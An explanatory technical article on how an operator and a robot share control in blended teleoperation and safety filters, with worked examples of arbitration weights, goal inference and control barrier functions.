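# Hidden authority sharing in blended teleoperation and robot safety filters

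## How can an operator and a robot both control one motion?

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous controller control a robot's motion at the same time. Engineers use it where a person knows what to do but has trouble steering the robot precisely enough, as with a robot arm on a wheelchair. Safety filters, a related technology, sit between the person's commands and the motors and change only the commands that would lead to danger. With either one, the person and the machine both contribute to the motion, and often nothing in the motion or on a screen shows who contributed which part.

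### The mug and the glass

Suppose a person is using a joystick to steer a robot gripper towards a mug on a table, with a glass a hand's width to the right of the mug. The software isn't told which object the person wants, so it estimates the target from the stick movements and a camera image, and works out how it would drive the gripper there. A separate layer of software, the last before the motors, limits the gripper's speed when it is within a few centimetres of the table top. The person steers forward, down and to the left while the software rates the glass as the more likely target. The gripper moves forward and down, but less to the left than the person steered, and slows as it nears the table.

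The operator command, u_h, is what the person asks for through the joystick or other input device. The robot command, u_r, is what the assisting controller would do by itself, which here is to move straight toward the glass. Arbitration is the rule that combines the two. It is typically a weighted average in which the robot's weight, called the arbitration weight α, runs from 0 (pure teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). The layer that acts near the table is a safety filter, which changes or replaces any command that would lead to a forbidden state and passes all others through. The executed command, u, is what the motors receive after blending and filtering.

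The case is invented, but laboratories have built most of it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a seven-jointed arm with a game controller while software inferred which object they wanted from their stick movements and a camera on the arm. The safety filter that acts after the blend is less common. Research on blending and research on safety filters have mostly developed separately, and Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, still described safety filters for control shared with a human as scarce.

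A blending controller needs an estimate of the person's goal, while a filter needs a description of what is forbidden. The blending controller alters the operator's command whenever its weight is above zero and its own command differs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the filter as checking each proposed command against defined constraints. In the mug case, when the robot is high above the table, the filter changes nothing, but the blend may be altering every movement.

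People accept sharing control with the robot because working without its help is tedious. According to *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences of everyday activities*, placing and turning a gripper takes six independent movements, plus at least one for the tool, and a wheelchair joystick supplies only two. Without assistance, the user has to keep switching the joystick between subsets of movements. For some users, assistance makes the task possible at all. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes an experiment in which a paralysed participant, controlling a robot arm through brain signals, could not complete a pick-and-place task alone but succeeded 93% of the time with an AI copilot. That figure measures their combined performance and doesn't show how much the participant's own signals shaped each movement.

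### What the operator may not know

An operator may not know how much the robot is contributing, why, or when its contribution changes. An operator who knows one of these may still not know the others.

The robot's share of control is hardest to see when all goes well. Suppose the estimate switches to the mug, so that the robot command and the operator command now have the same direction and speed. The gripper moves identically whether the robot's weight is a tenth or nine tenths, so an observer can't infer the weight from the motion until the commands diverge.

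When the robot's motion deviates from the operator's command, the operator has to work out why. A gripper that drifts to the right may be heading for the glass by mistake, or it may be swinging round to take the mug by its handle. A gripper that slows may have met the limit near the table, or the controller may be braking for an object it has mistaken for the target. The operator should steer hard against the robot in some of these cases and let it continue in others. Belsare and colleagues note that the user usually cannot observe the software's estimate and must guess whether the robot needs correcting.

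Each side's contribution also shifts during a single reach. Belsare and colleagues used a controller that gives the robot more weight as its confidence in the estimated goal rises, so the operator's share shrinks without anyone deciding that it should. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes assistance that can start moving an arm towards a likely object before the user has given a precise command.

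Existing displays tend to cover only one of these gaps. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave participants a dial that set the robot's weight and showed the current value as a percentage on a monitor, but the display didn't explain the reason for that weight. Belsare and colleagues drew a box around the object that the software took for the target, so participants could see what the robot was steering towards but not how much weight it had. In another condition, a synthetic voice named the target only when the estimate changed, so it mainly conveyed when the change happened.

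### Control and the feeling of control

Even a correct reading of the robot's blending weight would not show how much control the operator has. The operator's actual authority is how much a change in their command would change the executed command, and it can differ from one kind of change to another. Once the gripper reaches the speed limit near the table, pushing the stick further no longer makes it go faster, but turning the stick still changes its direction. The arm that Collier and colleagues built worked in roughly the opposite way. Except close to the goal, the stick set the speed, and arbitration applied only to direction. With the robot's weight at 1, participants still controlled whether the arm moved and how fast, but not its direction.

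Sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling a motion. A person can feel more or less in control than they actually are. If the robot's estimate of the goal is right and the gripper moves smoothly to the mug as the person pushes towards it, they may well feel in full control even though the robot has nine tenths of the weight. If the estimate is stuck on the glass, the same person may feel that they are fighting the robot even though they still have most of the weight. This mismatch is unsurprising under one leading theory of agency, which ties the feeling to whether an outcome matches what the person expected.

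### Surprises in the cockpit

The vocabulary for losing track of a machine's contribution comes from research on airliners. By the late 1980s, a flight management system could follow a programmed route through most of a flight, using many modes, or settings that determine what the automation controls and how. Pilots commanded some mode changes, but others happened because the aircraft had reached a target altitude or the system was keeping the speed within limits. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 28 of the reports they collected concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

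An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, also counted failures to act, such as when an aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent. A common source of these surprises is mode confusion, in which the operator thinks the system is in one mode while it is in another. Sarter and Woods called this a loss of "mode awareness", and used "mode error" for cases where the pilot then takes an action suited to the wrong mode.

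In their simulator study, twenty airline pilots had to abort a takeoff. 65% of them did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling thrust at that moment, so they did not disconnect it to get full manual control. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

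Woods and Sarter concluded that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and when feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. A blended arm can easily meet all three conditions. They also found that crews mostly discovered a mismatch from how the aircraft behaved, seldom from the displays, and that this could leave too little time to recover. The person with the joystick is in a similar position if the first sign of a wrong estimate is a gripper already closing on the glass.

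Sarter and Woods quote the questions that researcher Earl Wiener considered the most common on automated flight decks: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The list leaves out "How much is it doing?", probably because an autothrottle either controls thrust or does not. An operator working with a blending controller has to ask that question too.

### Why there is no handover to notice

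Engineers have distinguished shared control from traded control since Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank separated the two in 1978. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

Trading control involves an event, such as a button press or a change of mode label on a display. People can miss such events, as the pilots did, but a designer can make them more conspicuous. Blended control doesn't need to involve any such event. As the software grows more confident that the mug is the target, the robot's weight might climb gradually from 0.2 to 0.7 over two seconds, with no instant at which control passes from the operator to the robot. The stick keeps working throughout. One complaint that Woods and Sarter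 heard from pilots, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in", applies even more to this arm than to a cockpit.

How much this matters depends partly on the hardware. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argued for systems in which the automation pushes on the steering wheel or stick, while the position of the wheel remains the direct input to the vehicle. The driver feels the machine's part as a force and can give way to it or resist. In the mug case, the software mixes the two commands after the joystick, so the person can't feel through the stick that the gripper is going somewhere other than where they steered it. Abbink and colleagues made a similar objection to an aircraft scheme that added the pilot's stick movements to the automatic controller's inputs. They argued that because it is unclear what the automation is putting in, the pilot will find it difficult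 to understand when and how to disagree.

Safety filters fall between shared and traded control. A last-resort filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe region, then takes over completely, which amounts to a brief handover that the operator didn't request. De Winter and colleagues class automatic emergency braking, which works in much this way, as traded control. A smooth filter starts earlier and makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe. Oh and colleagues designed a smooth filter for racing drivers because abrupt overrides can surprise and confuse the person at the wheel. That reasoning is plausible, but the jolt of an abrupt override is also the operator's evidence that something has intervened, so the operator may not notice a filter that is gentle enough to avoid surprise.

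### Where people use such systems

Much of the research on blending concerns assistive arms. *Breathe with Me* (2025) lists the wheelchair-mounted arms JACO and iARM as devices in daily use, though they don't necessarily have blending controllers. *SAPS* (2026) cites recent assistive systems that use large pretrained models on robots in real homes while still letting operators teleoperate them directly.

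In robotic surgery, an older technique called the virtual fixture protects forbidden regions. Abbink and colleagues describe it as a repulsive force on the operator's control that grows as the operator nears the boundary. Lane-keeping assistance that applies torque to the steering wheel is a related technique, and it was already on the market when de Winter and colleagues wrote. The racing filter of Oh and colleagues has so far been tested only in simulation, with 83 people driving in a high-fidelity racing game.

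Humanoid teleoperation is hard to classify under these definitions. Software first maps the person's movement to a reference movement for the robot. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023) call this step retargeting in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*. The robot's control loop then generates the joint commands. In many systems, according to *GAE* (2026), the person commands only the arms or torso and a separate policy controls walking. Under the strict definition that de Winter and colleagues cite, software that keeps a machine stable is not sharing control, because the human could not do that part alone. But the operator's movements still pass through this software before any joint turns, so the question of whose motion it is still arises.

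Honda showed a prototype similar to the mug case at the CEATEC trade fair in Japan in October 2026. According to Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026), Honda's software estimates from the operator's eye and hand movements which object and grasp the operator intends, then corrects the position and angle of the remote hand. Ubergizmo watched a live demonstration but did not verify which of these functions were active.

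Other operators steer humanoids to produce training data. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. In *Teleopit* (2026), a policy trained on this kind of recording replaces the operator and supplies the reference movement, while the same motion tracker still drives the robot.

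## How does a blending controller set the operator's share?

A blending controller can reset the operator's share many times a second, and it does so on the basis of a guess about what the operator wants. The best-known recipe is the one that Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The software lists the goals the person might have and estimates how likely each one is. It then works out the command u_r that would take the robot to the likeliest goal, and averages it with the operator command:

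u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

The arbitration weight α rises with the software's confidence in the goal.

Many older kinds of assistance fit the same formula. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, mention a robot that completes the grasp once it is close enough to the target, which amounts to α jumping from 0 to 1, and another that controls the orientation of a cylinder while the user pushes it into a socket, so α is always 1 for rotation. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blend inputs, more than any other approach except optimization.

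In *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, Bowman and Zhang argue that a single α for the whole motion gives the robot too much weight in some directions of movement and too little in others. They set a separate weight for each of the six directions, so the operator's share is six numbers.

### Guessing the goal

Objects on a dining table move from day to day, so the software has to list the possible goals on the spot. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, then give each goal a probability by assuming that people move more or less efficiently towards what they want. For each goal, the software adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best remaining path, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The result measures the detour the person would have made if that were the goal. A goal's probability is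 proportional to its prior probability times e^(−detour), so goals that would make the person's path wasteful get low probabilities. Even a crude cost function, the sum of squared velocities along the path, worked well in practice.

The assumption about people is the weak point. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some of their users took direct paths while others made progress in one dimension at a time. A user who moves the gripper left before moving it forward will at first appear to want the leftmost object.

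The list of goals is another weak point because the software divides all the probability among the goals on it. If the person wants a spoon that isn't on the list, the probabilities of the mug and the glass still add up to 1. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, had the robot check whether any known goal explains the person's input well, and return control to the person if none does.

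The robot's assistance can also reinforce a wrong estimate of the person's goal. To save computation, some methods use only the gripper's starting and current positions. But once the robot is assisting, its own commands affect the current position. If it heads for the glass by mistake, the gripper gets closer to the glass, and the software counts this as evidence that the person wants the glass. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this loop by computing the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

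### Timid and aggressive arbitration

Two controllers with the same estimate of the goal can give the operator different shares. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee compared a timid rule with an aggressive one. Under the timid rule, the robot's share, α, rises with its confidence but levels off below 1, so the operator always keeps some weight. Under the aggressive rule, the robot takes over completely once its confidence passes a threshold. Users preferred the aggressive rule on hard tasks and the timid one when the robot inferred the wrong goal.

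To produce wrong goals, the experimenters had the software predict whichever object was closest and asked the user to reach for the farther one. The robot kept predicting the wrong object until the user's input was closer to the right one. Confidence also depended on distance, rising as the user got closer to the predicted object. The user steered with their own arm, which a camera tracked, so the robot's motion didn't directly change that distance. With a joystick, the distance would have to be measured from the gripper, so a distance rule would raise the robot's weight partly because of the robot's own movement, much like the loop that Javdani and colleagues describe.

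### The mug and the glass in numbers

In a top-down view of the table, each command can be written as (sideways, forward), with left as negative. In this example, the gripper is midway between the mug and the glass, so the direct course to the mug is (−0.6, 0.8) and the direct course to the glass is (0.6, 0.8). These directions change as the gripper moves, but they can be treated as fixed over a few readings.

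The mug and the glass each start with a probability of 0.5. The operator then steers left, which is three times as likely if they want the mug as if they want the glass. This raises the odds in favor of the mug from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. A second reading of the same kind raises the odds to 9:1, a probability of 0.9.

The controller now needs a rule that turns belief into α. Confidence here is the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0 at the start, 0.5 after one reading and 0.8 after two. The timid controller sets α equal to confidence, up to a ceiling of 0.6. The aggressive controller keeps α at 0 until confidence passes 0.4, then sets it to 1. These thresholds are invented, but they follow the two patterns above. After one reading, the timid controller gives the robot half the weight, while the aggressive one gives it full weight.

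If the person wants the mug, this is harmless, because the two commands are the same. But suppose the person wants the glass, and the first two readings were misleading because the person was steering round an obstacle. From the third reading on, the person steers right, towards the glass, and each reading favours the glass by 3 to 1.

| Reading | Stick | Belief in mug | Timid α | Aggressive α | Sideways motion (timid) | Sideways motion (aggressive) |
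|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | left | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At the third reading, the person steers right. The timid controller moves the gripper straight ahead, while the aggressive one keeps moving it left. At the fourth, the two objects are equally likely and the person has full control. At the fifth, the robot takes back its share, this time to go to the glass, and the motion doesn't change. Under the aggressive rule, the person's weight has gone from zero to full and back to zero in three readings, and only the first change was visible.

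The correction took only two readings because only two earlier readings had pointed the wrong way. After ten readings to the left, the odds would be about 59,000 to 1, and the robot would need ten to the right to bring them back to even, unless the designer caps the belief or discounts old readings. So the longer a robot has been confidently wrong, the longer it takes to yield to the operator.

The table also shows that the stick affects the motion both directly, through its weight of 1 − α in the average, and indirectly, through the estimate of the goal, while α describes only the direct effect. At the third reading under the aggressive rule, the stick has no weight in the average, but that reading starts to shift the belief, which gives the operator back control one step later.

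### When two safe commands average into a collision

The average of two safe commands can be unsafe, even when the robot has guessed the goal perfectly. Suppose a water jug stands between the gripper and the mug. The person steers round it on the left, u_h = (−0.6, 0.8), and the robot plans to go round it on the right, u_r = (0.6, 0.8). Either command would safely lead to the mug. With α at 0.5, the executed command is (0, 0.8), which drives the gripper into the jug.

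Other weights can fail too. The sideways part of the blend is 1.2α − 0.6. If clearing the jug takes a sideways speed of at least 0.3 in either direction, every α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. A smooth transfer of control from person to robot, which is much of the appeal of blending, has to pass through that range.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, explains why no choice of weights solves this. Similar weights are unsafe. A large weight for the robot overrides a good choice by the operator, and with a large weight for the operator, the robot isn't assisting. Trautman attributes the problem to the planner discarding all but one route before it uses the operator's command.

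Trautman's alternative is to keep all the safe routes and look for the most probable combination of what the operator is trying to do and what the robot should do. Leaving out other moving things in the scene, the probability of an operator course h and a robot course f is proportional to

exp(−(h − f)²/2γ) · p(h) · p(f)

Here p(h) is how plausible the operator's course is given the stick movements, and p(f) is how safe and efficient the robot's course is. The exponential is larger when the two courses are closer, and a smaller γ keeps the robot's course closer to the operator's.

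In the jug example, suppose the planner rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand route at 0.4. The controller multiplies each rating by an agreement factor of exp(−d²/0.5), where d is the distance between that route's command and the operator's. The left-hand command matches the operator's exactly, so that route's score stays at 0.4. The right-hand command is 1.2 away from the operator's, which gives a factor of about 0.06 and a score of about 0.03, so the robot goes left. It doesn't go straight ahead because a course through the jug has almost no probability to begin with.

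This changes the operator's role to effectively choosing the route, while the planner determines how the robot follows it. With the same numbers and narrow routes, the robot goes left whenever the stick's sideways value is below about −0.08, and right otherwise. Most stick movements therefore change very little, but a tiny one across that boundary sends the robot round the other side of the jug.

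Linear blending is a special case. Trautman shows that if the operator's command counts as certain and the robot has a single best course with some spread around it, the most probable combination is exactly a weighted average. The robot's weight is γ divided by the sum of γ and the variance of that spread, so the robot gets more weight when its plan has less spread. Trautman also objects to the common practice of using the operator's input to pick the robot's goal and then averaging it in again, because this counts the same evidence twice. This is a fair statistical objection to the method at the start of this section, though designers who want the operator to have extra influence may not mind.

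The proof that blending is suboptimal assumes Trautman's own model of safety, efficiency and agreement, and the 2015 paper reports no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), researchers later applied the framework to wheelchair navigation. *SAPS* provides some experimental evidence that averaging fails. It tested a fixed α of 0.5 whenever the person was steering, and in simulation people succeeded on 44% of attempts, the same as with no assistance. A rule that changed α according to how far the two commands agreed reached 75%. Averaging probably did badly because one of the tasks needed a long movement in the opposite direction to the robot's command, so half of one command cancelled half of the other and the robot stalled rather than crashed.

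A guard added to the average to ignore unsafe operator commands can also override an operator who is right. Trautman (2016) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. A crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming and steers straight on, knowing that the way through to the service lift is about to clear. The guard detects only the people in the way, so it overrides the operator.

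### Assisting before the goal is clear

Under the rules in the mug example, the robot does nothing when the goals are equally likely. Javdani and colleagues built a controller that can assist even then. They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when relevant information is hidden. Here the person's goal is hidden, and the joystick inputs are evidence about it.

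The ideal action has the lowest expected cost over everything that might happen from then on, which is too much to compute. Hindsight optimization is a shortcut that pretends the goal will become known straight after the next step. For each goal g, the software works out Q_g(a), the cost of taking action a now and then proceeding in the best way to g. It weights these costs by the belief b(g) and adds them up:

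Q(a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(a)

The robot then moves in the direction that reduces this sum fastest. Because the calculation assumes the goal is about to become known, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants.

Suppose the cost in the mug case is the remaining distance. When the two objects are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel and the robot contributes (0, 0.8), which moves the gripper straight ahead and closer to both. When the robot's belief in the mug is 0.75, its contribution is (−0.3, 0.8), and at 0.9 it is (−0.48, 0.8). One of Javdani and colleagues' illustrations shows the arm moving forward in this way with no user input. If the gripper were directly between the two objects, no movement would bring it closer to both, and the robot would wait.

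This method averages costs instead of commands. If the cost function includes the jug, hitting it has a high cost whichever object the person wants, so the average cost is also high.

This controller has no α. The balance between person and robot depends on the cost function, which can penalize departures from the motion the stick alone would produce. In their experiments, though, Javdani and colleagues calculated the costs as if the person were about to stop steering and the robot would finish alone. Their users worked faster with less input but gave the controller mixed ratings, partly because they had less control.

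### Learned assistants

In all these designs, an engineer wrote the rule that sets the operator's share, but in a learned assistant the share comes partly or wholly from training.

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Hagenow and colleagues found this method in 20 of the 195 papers they reviewed, eight of them from 2024 alone. One design scores each possible action and executes the acceptable one closest to the operator's command. It leaves an acceptable command unchanged but may greatly alter one that scores just below the threshold. Other designs train a network to produce the executed command directly from the operator's command and sensor data. Such a network has no internal number that represents the operator's weight, so measuring the operator's actual authority requires testing the network from outside.

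Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, removes the weight in a different way. The robot follows a movement primitive, a learned motion that returns to its course after a disturbance, and the controller treats the operator's input as the disturbance. The operator can push the robot off course, but the primitive then steers the robot back toward it.

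Diffusion models offer a more adjustable compromise. These models learn to turn random noise, step by step, into actions like those in their training data. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) adds some noise to the operator's action and then uses the model to remove it, because starting from pure noise would produce a sensible action unrelated to what the operator wants. The forward diffusion ratio controls how much noise is added. The operator's command passes unchanged when there is no noise and is almost entirely lost at the full amount. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) describes this as a balance between fidelity to the user and conformity to the learned behaviour, and notes that the ratio puts a formal bound on how far the output can depart from the user's action.

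A bound is less informative than a weight because it gives the largest possible change, not the actual one. The noise also makes the result partly random. Suppose the gripper passes the jug only at −0.6 or 0.6 in the training data, and the operator steers at −0.1. A moderate setting might shrink that to −0.08 and add noise with a spread of 0.6, so the same stick position could send the gripper left on one attempt and right on the next.

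The newest systems use vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SAPS* leaves the model alone and blends its output with the operator command, so α is back. Its agreement rule is worth working through:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two commands. When they point the same way, α is 0.998, at right angles it is 0.5, and when they are opposed it is 0.002. So the person has almost no weight while they agree with the robot and gets nearly all of it by steering the opposite way. But disagreement has to be fairly blunt to count. In the jug example the two commands pass on opposite sides, yet both mostly point forward, so cos θ is 0.28 and α is about 0.84. The blend is about (0.41, 0.8), which clears the jug safely on the side that the operator didn't choose.

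*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator influence the model's action while the model is still generating it. The operator gives a spoken instruction, and the model does the long reaching movements alone. When a detector finds that the robot is about to grasp or release something, the system hands control of the gripper to the operator and starts using their joystick command to guide the arm. It treats the command as an imprecise measurement of the operator's intended action. A setting called Σ_u controls how imprecise the command is assumed to be, and a smaller value keeps the motion closer to the command.

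Σ_u doesn't fix the operator's share by itself, so it isn't a direct substitute for α. In the simplest exact version of this calculation, the operator's weight is the variance of the model's predictions divided by the sum of that variance and Σ_u. With Σ_u at 0.04, the operator's weight is 0.2 if the model's variance is 0.01, and 0.8 if it is 0.16. The same stick movement therefore has more effect when the model's predictions vary more, and the operator has no obvious way to know how much they vary.

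In *I See What You Want* (2026), the operator steers first and the robot then takes over. While the operator steers, one model describes their apparent aim in a sentence. At the switch, that sentence becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which completes the task. The sentence, which the operator didn't write, is their only influence on the robot after the switch. The paper calls this shared autonomy, though under the older definitions it is traded control. It is also goal inference again, with a free description in place of a fixed list of objects.

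### Where the share changes without a signal

Song and colleagues tell the user about each handover with a message on the screen and a haptic signal through the joystick. Nothing in the control rules themselves produces such a signal, so designers have to add it, and a notice of the handover still doesn't show how much weight the stick has afterwards. In these designs, the operator's share can change silently when:

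- **The likeliest goal changes.** The robot command switches from one object to another, which is invisible if the operator is already steering towards the new one.
- **Confidence rises.** More readings in favour of the same goal, or just a shorter distance to it, give the robot more weight while the operator holds the stick still.
- **The operator lets go.** In *SAPS*, α becomes 1 whenever the joystick command is close to zero. A person who releases the stick to make the robot stop has given it full control.
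- **A timer runs out.** *SAPS* handles the gripper's fingers separately. On the real robot, once the user has opened or closed them, the model can't reverse this for five seconds, and then it can.
- **The robot is finishing an earlier plan.** Song and colleagues' model produces actions in batches. While it computes the next batch, the robot carries out actions from the previous one, and a new stick movement affects only what comes after them.
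- **The stick takes on a new meaning.** Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that translate a simple joystick into complex arm movements and adjust the translation as the goal becomes clearer, so that the same push produces a different motion.
- **The robot has learned the task.** *SARI* (2022) describes an arm that learns over several weeks of use to recognise that its user is reaching for the fridge, and then automates part of opening the door. The user may be making the same movements as in the first week, but the robot is doing more of the work.

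## How does a safety filter change the operator's command?

A safety filter needs a way to tell whether a command will lead to a forbidden state, but it doesn't have to guess what the operator wants.

### Speed caps and workspace limits

The simplest filter is a speed cap, such as the limit near the table in the mug example. Capping a command, which engineers call saturation, can change the direction of motion as well as the speed. Suppose each axis has its own cap of 0.2 metres per second, and the operator asks for 0.4 forward and 0.1 to the left. The cap halves the forward part and leaves the sideways part unchanged, so the gripper's direction changes from 14° left of straight ahead to 27°. Scaling both parts down together would keep the direction but slow the sideways movement.

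A workspace limit forbids positions instead of speeds, so the filter has to start slowing the gripper before it reaches the limit. A gripper that travels at 0.4 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 8 cm to stop. If the filter waited until the gripper reached the limit to remove the part of the command that points past it, it would act 8 cm too late. Waiting that long would work only for a robot that can stop instantly. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state in which failure is unavoidable. Their example is a car that accelerates toward stopped traffic. It doesn't collide immediately, but a few moments later no amount of braking will prevent a collision.

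### Safe states

A filter therefore has to look ahead. Oh and colleagues start from a margin g(x), where x is the state of the system, including its speed. The margin is negative if the system has already failed. In their racing game, it was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever was smaller. The safe set contains every state from which some way of driving would keep the margin from ever going negative.

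The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does the safest possible thing from now on:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows if the system executes command u in state x. If the worst moment is now, V(x) is the present margin. If it comes later, V(x) is the value of the next state under the best available command. The safe set is all the states where V(x) is at least zero.

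For the gripper, V is the distance to the limit minus the braking distance. When the gripper is 10 cm from the limit and moving toward it at 0.4 m/s, its braking distance is 8 cm, so V is 2 cm. At 6 cm and the same speed, V is −2 cm, which means the gripper hasn't reached the limit yet but can no longer stop before it.

Few systems are this easy to calculate. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods can handle at most about six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their racing filter uses 133 numbers to describe the car and its surroundings, so they trained a neural network to approximate the value function. The training took more than three weeks.

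### Taking over at the edge

A last-resort filter passes u_h unchanged while V(x) is above zero. Otherwise, it replaces u_h with the safest command available to it.

In the gripper example, the operator's 0.4 m/s command passes unchanged until the gripper is 8 cm from the limit, and then the filter brakes as hard as it can. The operator's actual authority drops from full to zero in one step. The main advantage of this design is that it leaves the operator in control for as long as the safe set allows. But the replacement command does not depend on the stick input, so the filter also overrides an operator who has just started to steer away. The operator regains control as soon as V rises above zero, and may then trigger another takeover if still pushing towards the limit.

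### Slowing down early

A smooth filter limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. It relies on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In the standard form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter looks for the command u that has the smallest squared difference from the requested one and satisfies

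dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The constant k determines how quickly h may fall. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall. Even if h always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it follows the curve h(0)·e^(−kt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

In one dimension, let h be the distance to a limit, and suppose the gripper takes on any commanded speed at once. The condition then says that the speed towards the limit can't exceed k·h. With k at 2 per second, an operator who holds the stick at 0.4 m/s gets the following:

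| Distance to limit, h | Highest permitted speed, 2h | Executed speed | Share of command lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.40 m/s | none |
| 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s | none |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 50% |
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 75% |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 90% |

To the operator, the robot can seem sluggish. The gripper takes 1.15 seconds instead of 0.45 to move from 20 cm to 2 cm, never fully stops, and doesn't jolt when the filter starts to act. A worn motor, a slow connection or a low speed setting could feel much the same. The operator could test for a filter by pulling back, since the filter doesn't slow movement away from the limit, but they would only think to try this if they already suspected a filter.

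The value of k sets how early the filter intervenes. With k at 8 per second, the same command would pass unchanged until the gripper was 5 cm away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that ranges from a permissive check to early, damped intervention. Intervening earlier makes the corrections gentler but changes more of the operator's commands.

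Oh and colleagues built their smooth filter from the value function itself. They define a second function, Q(x, u), as the smallest future margin if the system executes u now and the safest commands afterwards. The filter picks the command closest to u_h that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is a setting from 0 up to, but not including, 1, unrelated to the γ in Trautman's formula. Suppose V is 1 metre and γ is 0.9. If the driver's command has a Q of 0.5 metres, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that has a Q of at least 0.9. With γ at 0, any command that keeps the car in the safe set passes. As γ approaches 1, V can hardly fall at all. The rule in the table, checked 30 times a second as in the racing game, corresponds to a γ of about 0.93.

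The usual barrier condition compares h in the current state with h in the next state, so the filter needs a model of the dynamics to predict the next state. Q already includes the effect of the command, because the network learned from experience in the game which commands in which states led to small margins. The filter therefore only has to evaluate Q for a candidate command, which was useful because the game's tyre and engine physics were a black box to the researchers.

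Inside the safe set, at least one command always satisfies the constraint, because the safest command has a Q equal to V(x), which is at least γV(x) when V(x) isn't negative.

### A humanoid that operates electrical switches

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, put a smooth filter on a real robot and added two ways for the filter to stop the operator's commands entirely. They wanted to keep an imprecise command from making the robot touch the wrong switch, since switches of the same type often sit side by side.

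The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid with hand movements. A rigid tool on the robot's right wrist works the switch handles. Before the trials at each standing position, the robot stands still while a depth camera in its head records the scene. The software fits boxes around the two switches and two areas of wall, using image regions selected for each scene. The operator chooses a target switch, and the software removes that switch's box so the tool can touch the switch. The filter then keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls.

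About 50 times a second, the robot's control software converts the operator's hand positions into a command for the 14 arm joints. The filter predicts how that command would move each of the tool's eight corners. The remaining distance to the 5 cm boundary may shrink by at most 35% per cycle. If the command meets this condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest command that does. The 35% limit is equivalent to a k of 17.5 in the gripper example, so a tool approaching at 0.4 m/s would begin to slow only about 2.3 cm before the boundary, much later than with the filter in the table.

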